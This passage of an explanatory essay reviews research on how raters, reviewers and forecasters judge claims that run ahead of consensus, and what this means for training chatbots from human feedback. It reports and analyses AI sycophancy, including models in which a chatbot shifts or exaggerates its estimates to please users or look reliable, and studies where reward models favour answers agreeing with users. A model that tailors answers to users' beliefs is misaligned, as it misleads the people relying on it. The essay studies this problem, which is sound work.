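
In the example, the rater sees only whether the source reports or denies C. Real answers usually give reasons, and a rater who reads them may learn more about the source than from the claim alone. To bring a source that reports C back up to 63 per cent, the reasons would have to be about six times as likely to come from a good source as from a poor one. An expert might recognise an argument that good, but a rater without the relevant training might not, and fluent chatbots can produce plausible reasons for false claims. Checking references can also help, but only if they contain evidence the rater has not already taken into account, so looking up the official position again would not help.

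Raters may also value boldness. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu show that when only the worker knows how accurate their own information is, the worker may defy an instruction to look talented, since someone with poor information has more reason to obey. A rater who thinks this way might reward a chatbot for contradicting the WHO. That would help correct claims that are ahead of consensus, but it would also help discredited ones such as cold fusion.

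Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that the pressure to conform in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model depends on the question having two possible answers, one of which the reader already favours. They study a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable on every subject as it is on the subjects it advertises. When the answer is a number, weak evidence should move an estimate only a little from what the user expected, and strong evidence should move it further. An estimate far from what the user expected therefore makes the chatbot look reliable, so the company gains if the chatbot exaggerates.

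Suppose a user expects a drug to shorten an illness by two days, and the chatbot's best estimate is four. With Cheng and Reshidi's illustrative reliability figures, the best answer for the company's reputation is about 5.6 days if users never check, and 4.4 days if they check a quarter of answers. Some exaggeration remains even if they check every answer. This result is less hopeful than Gentzkow and Shapiro's, in which enough feedback makes newspapers completely honest.

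Conformity returns in Cheng and Reshidi's model if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check tends to expose an unreliable chatbot, so the company gains by keeping answers close to what users expect. In one of their examples, the chance of a check rises from zero for an unsurprising answer to a quarter for a very surprising one, and the chatbot shifts about 85 per cent of its estimates towards the user's belief. The model covers users, not paid raters, but raters short of time might well check in the same way. Their work also suggests that removing rewards for agreement would not be enough to end sycophancy, because the chatbot in their model conforms even though agreement earns no reward.

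Concern for reputation can distort a source's answer even if the source in the worked example can state a probability, such as "68 per cent", instead of reporting or denying C. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a model by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen in which an expert gains by misreporting whenever the evaluator expects the truth. In the most informative outcome they found, the expert conveys at most two different messages, however finely graded the underlying evidence is. Two messages are too few to distinguish private probabilities of 55, 68 and 90 per cent from one another.

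Hörner and Onuchic (2026) pose the most direct challenge to the argument in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, which applies their model to the comparisons used in RLHF. A judge hears two answers, one from an expert who knows the truth and one from a "quack" who knows nothing. The judge wants to pick the expert and has some rough knowledge that rules out certain answers. The choice is easy if only one answer is plausible, but if both are, the judge can't tell which speaker is the expert. A judge who then tosses a coin encourages the quack to give moderate answers, because these are the most likely to seem plausible.

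Hörner and Onuchic show that the judge can prevent this by favouring the more extreme answer only when two seem equally credible. In one case they work out, the judge picks the more extreme answer about half the time when both are mild, rising to 78 per cent of the time when it is as extreme as possible. The quack then gains nothing by moderating an answer, and the expert does best by telling the truth. A developer could try this by telling raters to prefer the less expected of two answers that seem equally credible.

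The rule would have done little in March 2020 to help the claim that COVID-19 was airborne. In Hörner and Onuchic's basic model, the judge's knowledge is imprecise but never rules out the truth, so the expert's honest answer always seems plausible. But a rater who believed WHO's fact check would have ruled out the true answer and kept the false one, leaving no tie for the rule to break.

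## What studies of raters have measured

The argument that fair-minded raters mark down surprising claims is so far based on theory and on research about newspapers and offices. To test it directly, an experimenter would mix correct claims that were ahead of consensus with similar claims that turned out false, show them to raters who did not know the outcomes, and compare the scores with what each rater had believed beforehand. No such experiment is known. The best-known cases would be hard to use, because few people who lived through 2021 could rate an answer about airborne spread of COVID-19 as if they did not know how the dispute ended.

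Researchers have measured whether people prefer answers that agree with the user, whether they notice errors, how they react to confident and cautious wording, and whether an argument can shift a belief they already hold. In most of these studies, the researchers knew the right answer in advance, and it was also the consensus answer.

### Agreement with the person who asks

The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which examined which features of an answer predicted a person's choice. The study used 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train its early chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each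 feature a weight and turns the sum of the weights into a probability.

Other things being equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, for instance from 50 to 56 per cent. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in held-out data. A large reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72 per cent, so the list probably left out little that mattered.

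Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran a similar analysis in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, using about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. GPT-4-Turbo, a later OpenAI model, scored the answers on most of 29 properties. In 388 of the questions the user voiced an opinion, and voters rewarded support for that opinion more than any other property, ahead of rich information and good formatting. Another 401 questions contained a mistake or a bias. Correcting it was not among the three properties voters rewarded most, but it was the property GPT-4-Turbo rewarded most when it judged the same pairs of answers.

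Researchers usually treat these results as evidence of sycophancy. The results also bear on how raters judge answers that contradict their own beliefs, because in both datasets the user and the rater were the same person. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, and the crowd workers who supplied Anthropic's comparisons had written the messages themselves. Suppose a visitor in March 2020 had written, "The virus isn't airborne, so do I need to open the windows?" The question shows what the rater already believed, so a vote for the answer that didn't challenge that belief would also be a vote against the answer that contradicted it.

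Neither study shows that the rejected answers were true. Many of the stances in Li and colleagues' sample were presumably matters of opinion, and users who make factual claims are often right, so agreeing with them is often accurate. Sharma and colleagues accounted for truthfulness separately, but they used GPT-4 to judge what was true. The ranking for stated opinions is also rough, because it comes from fitting 29 weights to 388 votes.

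Li and colleagues also compared how much mistakes affected which answers people and GPT-4-Turbo preferred. They report the chance that an answer is preferred to another when it is better in this respect and equal in all others.

| Better on | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 63% | 76% |
| Moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| Minor errors | 49% | 50% |

The study concludes that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo. But GPT-4-Turbo had an advantage, because it had also decided what the errors were. Four authors checked the errors it reported and agreed with 85 per cent of them, so in some disputes the voter may have been right and the model wrong.

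The study's treatment of errors also makes it a poor guide to claims ahead of consensus. GPT-4-Turbo first labeled whether it could reliably check each answer, and the researchers dropped those it could not. This sensible precaution would tend to remove recent and unsettled questions. Any correct claim ahead of consensus that remained would probably have counted as an error, because GPT-4-Turbo would have checked it against what was generally believed when its training data ended.

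### When the user is wrong and someone else rates

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues used raters who were not the user. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from a published benchmark and a podcast about health fads, and had an imaginary user state each one and ask for a comment. For each misconception, five crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user, with reasons, and one that agreed. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

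Raters mostly chose the correction over the answer that agreed with the misconception, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Difficulty was based on how likely Anthropic's model Claude 2 rated each misconception to be true. "Coronavirus was caused by 5G" was among the easiest, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" was among the hardest. The paper's more striking percentages are for the reward model behind Claude 2, not for people. That model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, and above a correction with reasons 45 per cent of the time on the hardest items.

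The raters' mistakes in this test seem to come from ignorance, since astronomers know what colour the sun is and a rater with a search engine could have found out. In March 2020, a search would have strengthened the mistaken belief that COVID-19 was not airborne. Denying raters internet access therefore made the task in Sharma and colleagues' study harder, but it might make raters fairer to claims that are ahead of consensus.

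Such a test depends heavily on its date. For example, the list includes "face masks don't work to prevent COVID transmission" as a misconception, but the US surgeon general told the public much the same thing at the end of February 2020. A careful rater that week would probably have preferred the answer that the 2023 answer key treats as sycophantic.

### Confident errors and cautious answers

Raters may mark down an answer that gives airborne spread a 50 per cent chance because it sounds unsure, whatever they believe about the virus. The main evidence comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). In its first experiment, one group of crowd workers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important, while another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides,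 most of them written by language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

They then gave the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. New groups of crowd workers rated the results. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models made, the researchers also checked a sample of the texts. The table shows how often the crowd workers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

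| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers found an error | Authors found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts contained the most errors, and crowd workers noticed the fewest in them. For every 100 cautious texts in which the authors found an error, crowd workers reported errors in about 57, compared with 21 for ordinary texts and 9 for assertive ones. These ratios are approximate because the authors checked only part of the collection. Crowd workers missed these errors even though they were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Cautious texts also received the lowest scores for overall quality, and the correlation between assertiveness and quality scores across all the texts was 0.68.

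A confident tone could lead a rater with no firm view to accept a claim ahead of consensus, such as "COVID-19 spreads through the air". But the same tone would help "COVID-19 is not airborne" just as much, so the rater would choose between the two based on prior belief. An answer that gives a hedged probability, as the evidence standard recommends, would be the most likely to lose approval.

None of these studies, however, tested an answer that states a probability, such as "The chance is about 50 per cent" in reply to a question about airborne spread. Hosking and colleagues told the models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it did not know much about the subject and described ordinary gin instead, which raters had good reason to mark down. Li and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters clearly disliked answers that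 admitted limits, but in those answers the chatbot was admitting that it could not fully deal with the request. A stated probability is a usable answer, and people may treat it differently from an admission of ignorance.

Hosking and colleagues also found that raters have trouble separating one fault from another. As an attention check, they sometimes paired a text with a request it had not been written for. This made the text irrelevant but did not affect its accuracy, yet crowd workers reported more factual errors in the mismatched texts. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find faults to fit it. In the same way, a rater who disbelieved the airborne claim might judge the answer unclear or badly organised. A developer looking at the scores would then see complaints about the writing but no sign that the rater disputed the claim about the virus.

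### Familiar wording

Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and to think that easily read statements are more likely to be true. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this tendency in ratings of chatbot answers. To measure familiarity, they used the probability that a base model, a language model trained only to continue text, gives to an answer. An answer full of common phrases in a common order gets a high probability, and an oddly written one gets a low probability. They then assumed that raters reward an answer according to

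reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text) + noise.

If α is zero, familiarity does not matter. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good answers tends to win.

The researchers estimated α from a dataset in which people had rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They used 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question that had equal correctness ratings. In these pairs, raters tended to find the more predictable text more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when it went from clearly less predictable than the other answer to clearly more predictable, a change of two standard deviations.

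That is a much larger effect than the 6 points for any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' data, though the scales differ. Some of the effect may be a reasonable preference for competent writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a paper on AI judges, cites earlier findings that improbable text is often defective. When researchers make a model choose less likely words, incoherence rises more clearly than novelty. Raters with no preference for familiar text would still mark down incoherent answers.

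The larger difficulty is that familiar wording can express an unfamiliar claim. "COVID-19 spreads through the air" was an ordinary English sentence even when the claim was ahead of consensus, and a base model's score for a long answer depends on hundreds of words other than those that state the claim. *Verbalized Sampling* also compared only answers with equal marks for correctness. This removes much of the effect in question here, because a rater who thought a surprising claim false would have given the answer a low mark for correctness. The study found an additional disadvantage for unusual text, on top of any loss for seeming wrong. An early claim would suffer from it if it needed unfamiliar terms or an unfamiliar line of argument.

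### Judges who already hold a strong view

The studies so far either inferred what raters believed or did not ask. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) selected raters by their beliefs. From 650 candidates, it recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks.

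Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then gave a final answer after three rounds of discussion with AI advisers. In consultancy sessions, a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned side. In debate sessions, one adviser argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

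The consultancy sessions come closest to a rater reading an unwelcome answer. In 223 of them, the adviser argued against what the judge had just said.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's position | Mainstream judges who switched | Sceptical judges who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 78% of 40 | 72% of 43 |
| Right | Wrong | 61% of 76 | 39% of 64 |

Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but their figures show that judges gave way in about 60 per cent of these sessions. Judges switched more often when the adviser was right, which suggests that the quality of the evidence had some influence, but mainstream judges were still easy to talk out of correct answers. These results count against the idea that raters simply reject whatever contradicts them. Given time and a persuasive case, many raters might have accepted a correct claim, such as airborne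 spread of the virus in March 2020, or a false one, such as cold fusion in spring 1989.

Unlike ordinary raters, who usually read a finished answer, the judges in these sessions could question the adviser over three rounds. They judged whether a claim was true and did not have to score the adviser, so the results do not show whether they thought less of an adviser who contradicted them. The two groups also had similar accuracy at the start of the debate sessions, 64 per cent for mainstream judges and 62 per cent for sceptics, so their general outlook on the pandemic made little difference to how well they judged these claims.

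Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser, left it at about 60. Debate also improved calibration. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better. After consultancy, the judges' stated probabilities were less informative than if they had always said 50 per cent, which would score 0.25.

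It is less clear whether debate weakened the influence of prior beliefs. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics gained about 5 points, which could be chance (p = 0.2), and a test of whether debate narrowed the difference between the groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13). Judges' initial confidence seemed to matter more. Among judges who started with a wrong answer, 62 per cent of those with little confidence in it were right after the debate, compared with 50 per cent of the moderately confident and 33 per cent of the very confident. The very confident group is the one that would have included a rater who had just read "FACT" on a WHO page.

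Debate also needs evidence. In this study both advisers had references to cite, and the researchers had removed claims whose truth depended heavily on the date. (Human judges saw only COVID-19 claims, and the researchers used claims about climate change to test AI judges.) In March 2020 both sides of the airborne question had published evidence to cite. A debate might have moved a rater's estimate from 5 per cent towards 50, a real improvement, but it could not have settled the question.

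*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) includes a study of the biases of paid crowd workers who fact-checked political statements. On the whole, the workers overestimated how truthful the statements were, and the more they liked the speaker, the more they overestimated. The study found no sign that workers judged a statement differently when its politics matched their own, as they might if they favoured claims that suit their beliefs. Workers who were more confident in their ability to judge truth were less accurate, and so, to the researchers' surprise, were those who reported a stronger belief in science. Raters who are lenient overall may still be harsh towards a particular kind of claim, and party affiliation is only a loose guide to what someone thinks of a given statement. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every rater defends a prior belief whenever an answer threatens it.

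### Other reasons for a low mark

When a rater marks down an answer that contradicts the consensus, one possible reason is that the rater doesn't know the answer is correct, rather than that the rater objects to the contradiction. The hardest misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study are the clearest example. Unlike the penalty on an early claim, this kind of error disappears when raters can look up the answer.

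Haste can also affect ratings. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied how people labelled summaries as faithful or unfaithful to the original document. Under the benchmarks' rule, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but in four widely used collections people's labels followed the average quality of the sentences, as scored by five language models. A manual check confirmed that many summaries labelled faithful contained real errors. Raters who work this way would mark down an early claim mainly when it was the whole answer. They might not mark down a long, otherwise conventional reply about ventilation for saying "the virus is airborne" in its fourth paragraph, because they would not stop to consider the claim.

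Style is harder to rule out, because it tends to vary with content. An answer that departs from the official position has more to explain than one that repeats it, so it is likely to be longer, more qualified and more technical. Each of these can change a score by itself. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that the effect of style on votes is difficult to separate from real preference, and that even a slow reply may count against a model. To isolate the effect of the claim, a researcher would have to write both answers in the same style and at the same length, and none of the large collections of votes can provide such pairs.

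Some low ratings reflect real disagreement about something other than the facts. A rater might accept that the virus could be airborne and still think it irresponsible for a chatbot to say so while health agencies were asking the public to wash their hands. Many of the stances in Li and colleagues' data probably involve disputes of this sort. A single preference vote does not show whether the rater thought the claim was false or thought a chatbot should not be making it.

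A rater's score may also not reflect a settled view. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same or a very similar item more than once. The paired ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs in one dataset and 240 of 673 in another. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

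Inattention could explain some of this inconsistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, but they report that it persists among people who pass attention checks. The errors also did not cancel out. In the second dataset, the less consistent raters gave lower scores for harm, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. The ratings concerned harm and general quality, so they do not show how consistently people judge facts. But if factual ratings are even roughly as unstable, a single low mark for an early claim is weak evidence of what the rater believed, and a researcher would need repeated ratings from the same people to detect a modest penalty for such claims.

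None of these studies measured whether a surprising claim lowers the rater's opinion of its source, as the theory of the fair-minded rater predicts. One experiment comes close to testing whether such an opinion affects ratings. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed what people believed about an AI agent's abilities and found that their preferences between its courses of action changed too. However, the agent was choosing actions and made no factual claims. A researcher could test the prediction for chatbots by asking raters how reliable they think the system is before and after it contradicts the WHO.

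## How experts treat early claims in peer review and forecasting

Like raters, scientists who review papers and grant applications and professional forecasters have to judge claims before the evidence is complete. Their judgements often stay on record, so researchers can compare them with what happened later. These experts also know their subjects far better than most chatbot raters. If they still mark down claims for being unexpected, hiring better-informed raters will not be enough to solve the problem.

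### Reviewers and unwelcome results

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists, who used rewards a great deal, denied it. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) made up an experiment on the question and sent a write-up to 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal, who thought it was a real submission. They all received the same introduction and methods. Some also received results that supported the behaviourist view, while others received the same graph and tables with two of the labels swapped, so that the results contradicted it. A third group received no results and was told that the results section was still being prepared. The table shows the average scores each group gave, on a scale from 0 to 6.

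| | Results support behaviourism | Results contradict it | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored identical methods much lower when those methods led to an unwelcome result. Reviewers who saw no results were about as willing to publish the paper as those who saw welcome results.

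The paper also accidentally described dividing eight children evenly by three. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers with welcome results pointed out this mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 with unwelcome results. People may therefore check a claim harder when they dislike it. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, this habit pushed the chatbot towards its users' beliefs. But the numbers are small, and the opposite pattern appeared in two further groups who saw ambiguous results, where 54 per cent noticed the mistake when the paper's discussion favoured behaviourism and 29 per cent when it did not.

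Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for, but Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) studied people whose beliefs were clearer. Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, describes how Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom about a third replied. Each respondent assessed an invented telepathy experiment with a good or bad design and positive or negative results. Both groups rated experiments more highly when the results agreed with their beliefs. The tendency looked stronger among the sceptics, though that difference could be chance (p < 0.10). Since the two groups held opposite views about telepathy, at least one of them was marking down results that pointed towards the truth.

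A fair-minded reviewer has some reason to distrust a result that contradicts a strong prior belief. Someone who thinks telepathy is impossible should suspect that an experiment that finds it has a hidden flaw, such as a careless assistant. But this suspicion doesn't justify a lower mark for the written procedure, which the reviewer can judge without knowing the result. *Of preferences and priors* used that fact to look for bias in four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants rated the quality of a politically sensitive study before they knew whether its results suited their party, and their ratings served as a benchmark. The ratings of those who knew the results departed from the benchmark, and their beliefs and their wishes each had an independent effect. If they had only been reasoning from strong priors, their wishes would have had no separate effect.

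The participants in those four studies were partisans rather than experts, but training may not help. In a 2023 conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani report that when psychological scientists and undergraduates judged invented findings, beliefs about the hypothesis influenced the scientists more. Scientists presumably have firmer beliefs about psychology to begin with.

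Reviewers also seem to prefer papers that report an effect over papers that find none. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a randomised trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each assessed one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main result was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, gave its methods higher marks and found fewer errors in it. This preference might even help some claims that are ahead of consensus, since a study that reported airborne spread of COVID-19, for example, would have had a positive result.

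Mahoney's paper did well when reviewers could not see the results, which is the most practical clue in these experiments. A developer could have raters judge an answer's reasoning with the conclusion hidden, which might keep them from marking down an early claim for its conclusion alone. But raters could often infer the conclusion from the reasoning. A rater who read about aerosols surviving for three hours would easily guess that the answer favoured airborne spread.

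### Novelty in grant applications

A claim can also be unexpected because it is novel, meaning that it combines things nobody has combined before. This is different from contradicting the consensus. The claim that COVID-19 spreads through the air contradicted the WHO but was hardly novel, since scientists had long known that measles spreads that way. A proposal to treat one disease with a drug used for another may be novel without contradicting anyone.

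*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) measured how novelty affects grant scores at a US medical school that was inviting research ideas on hormone-related diseases. There, 142 of the school's researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned applications from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. A librarian gave every application standard medical keywords. To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues calculated the share of each application's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles.

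The most novel application was estimated to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after allowing for the topic, the applicant's publications and features such as the number of references. The most novel fifth of applications accounted for most of this difference. At low levels of novelty, a small increase raised the score. An earlier version of the study, as summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, attributed only a minority of the penalty to doubts about the feasibility of novel projects.

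Without the adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which is not clearly different from zero. Boudreau and colleagues could randomize the reviewers but not the novelty of the proposals, and nobody observed how good the proposed research was. They acknowledge that novel projects may have worse prospects on average, in which case the reviewers would have been right to give them lower scores.

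The random assignment allows a firmer conclusion about expertise. Reviewers gave lower scores to applications close to their own field, with the closest pairings scoring about one point below the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists see more faults. Specialists were no more forgiving of novelty than other reviewers, so replacing ordinary raters with specialists might produce sharper criticism without making early claims more likely to score well.

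### What became of rejected and unusual papers

Editors sometimes turn down work that later becomes important. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 articles submitted to three leading medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals accepted 62, and 757 of the rejected articles appeared elsewhere. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited articles, 12 of them without peer review.

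That result is weaker evidence against the three journals than it sounds. They published only 62 of the 819 articles, or 7.6 per cent. If they had chosen at random, they would still have had about a one in three chance of missing all of the top 14. On average, the articles they accepted attracted more citations than those they rejected, and articles rejected after review did better than those editors rejected at once. The editors and reviewers could generally tell stronger work from weaker, but this did not help them pick out the few articles at the very top.

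Other evidence favours the reviewers. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes a study of economics journals by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna, who could follow rejected papers because economists often post drafts before publication. Even among the rejected papers, those that reviewers had scored higher later received more citations. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that a journal of social simulation had rejected few papers that later became highly cited. Its rejected papers that were published in other journals received 13.7 citations on average, compared with 34.4 for those it accepted.

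Comparisons like these are rough because the decision affects the outcome. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* points out that researchers disproportionately cite articles from prominent journals, so acceptance brings extra citations. Rejected papers may also improve after reviewers comment on them. A chatbot developer would face a similar problem if it judged raters by how popular their preferred answers later became, because training would have spread those answers.

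Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 661,643 articles published in 2001 rather than any one journal's decisions. They counted the pairs of journals in each article's citations that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. One high-scoring article reported how valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, acts on cells. It cited a journal on gene expression alongside psychiatry journals that had never been paired with it. About 89 per cent of articles made no new pairings. Wang and colleagues called the top 1 per cent in each field highly novel and followed them for 15 years.

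Highly novel articles were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited 1 per cent in their field when citations were counted over less than three years. From the fourth year they were more likely to be in that group, and after 15 years their odds were 57 per cent higher. This recognition came mainly from other fields. Highly novel articles never gained an advantage within their own field, which is where their reviewers usually come from. They also appeared in journals with lower average citation rates than comparable articles did.

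A rare event is still rare after its odds rise by 57 per cent. If one in a hundred conventional articles becomes a major success, about 1.6 in a hundred highly novel ones do. Highly novel articles were also more likely to end up among the least cited 10 per cent. A reviewer who expected any one of them not to become a major success would usually have been right. *The myth of delayed recognition*, in *The Scientist*, adds that full-scale examples, in which researchers ignore an article for five years and then cite it heavily, are rare. Wang and colleagues found a delay on average, which is compatible with dramatic cases being rare.

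Citations do not measure truth either. Scientists cited the 1989 cold fusion paper many times, often to report that they could not repeat the experiment, while a correct finding in a small field may receive almost no citations. The citation studies show that recognition can be slow and that early judges miss some work of lasting interest, but not how often reviewers reject claims that contradict the consensus and later prove true. A developer would need to know how often raters do this.

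### Ideas scored before and after the experiment

Rewarding approval would be less of a problem if people's judgement of a claim on first reading resembled their judgement after the evidence arrives. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared the two in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They used research ideas for getting better results from language models, some by human experts and some by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Experts had already scored the written ideas and found the AI ideas more novel. Si and colleagues then assigned 43 of the ideas at random to researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying them out and writing up the results. New reviewers scored the finished projects on the same 10-point scale, without knowing where the ideas came from.

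| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. On most measures, an idea's first score only weakly predicted its second.

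The first reviewers had been generous because they had no results to judge. One wrote that an idea would make "a solid paper" if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that they might not. The second reviewers could see that a method barely improved on a simpler one, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some of the AI plans also relied on large panels of human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money. Excluding the six affected ideas did not change the conclusion.

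The first judges in Si and colleagues' study overrated ideas that looked new, whereas Boudreau and colleagues found that judges marked down highly novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting unusual combinations of keywords, while Si and colleagues asked reviewers how novel an idea seemed, and an idea can seem novel while staying well within the field. The ideas those reviewers rated were also proposals, and a reviewer can welcome a proposal without believing that it will work. But a rater who believes that COVID-19 does not spread through the air has to change that belief to accept an answer that says it does.

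The study gives developers a reason not to simply award extra marks for novelty. That rule would have favoured the AI ideas at the first scoring, but the experiments did not confirm their lead.

### When bold forecasts pay

Forecasts are easier to check than research papers because a company's earnings or the winner of an election soon becomes known. Researchers can therefore test whether forecasters who depart from the consensus tend to be right, and whether employers reward them for it.

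In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000) studied the careers of analysts who forecast company earnings. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy. They also stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect given these risks. Although employers could have judged these analysts by the published earnings alone, they seem to have also penalized departures from the consensus. But bold inexperienced analysts may also have done other things their employers disliked, which career records cannot rule out.

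The penalty does not seem to reflect a general weakness in bold forecasts. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Michael Clement and Senyo Tse (2005) called a revised forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. If an analyst had forecast earnings of $2.00 a share and the consensus was $2.10, a new forecast of $2.30 would be bold and one of $2.05 would be herding. Bold forecasts were more accurate on average, and analysts with a good record, more experience or a larger employer made more of them. Clement and Tse concluded that bold forecasts contain more of the analyst's private information.

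In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed that people who correctly predict a rare and extreme event tend to be worse forecasters overall. They derived the result from a mathematical model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

The reason is a selection effect. Good forecasters know that most promising products fail, so they predict a hit only on strong evidence. Poor forecasters give too little weight to the failures and predict many more hits, so a larger number of their predicted hits come true. In the following invented example, careful and reckless forecasters each judge 10,000 products, of which 500 become hits.

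| | Careful forecasters | Reckless forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Hits they predicted | 100 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Failures they wrongly predicted would be hits | 95 of 9,500 | 2,850 of 9,500 |
| Share of their "hit" predictions that came true | 51% | 8% |
| Share of all their predictions that came true | 95% | 69% |

Of the 350 correct predictions of a hit, 250 came from reckless forecasters. An investor who hired someone for correctly predicting a hit would therefore choose a reckless forecaster 71 per cent of the time. To avoid this, the investor would have to count the 2,850 false alarms too.

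In the earlier example of good and poor sources, good sources recognised nearly every true claim, so correctly reporting a surprising one made a source look good. Here, careful forecasters wait for strong evidence and miss most of the claims that turn out to be true, so a correct prediction counts against the person who made it. Confirmation should restore a source's reputation only if good sources are usually willing to make the claim when it is true.

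If chatbot training gave a bonus for early claims that come true but no penalty for those that don't, it could reward recklessness.

### Forecasts of AI progress

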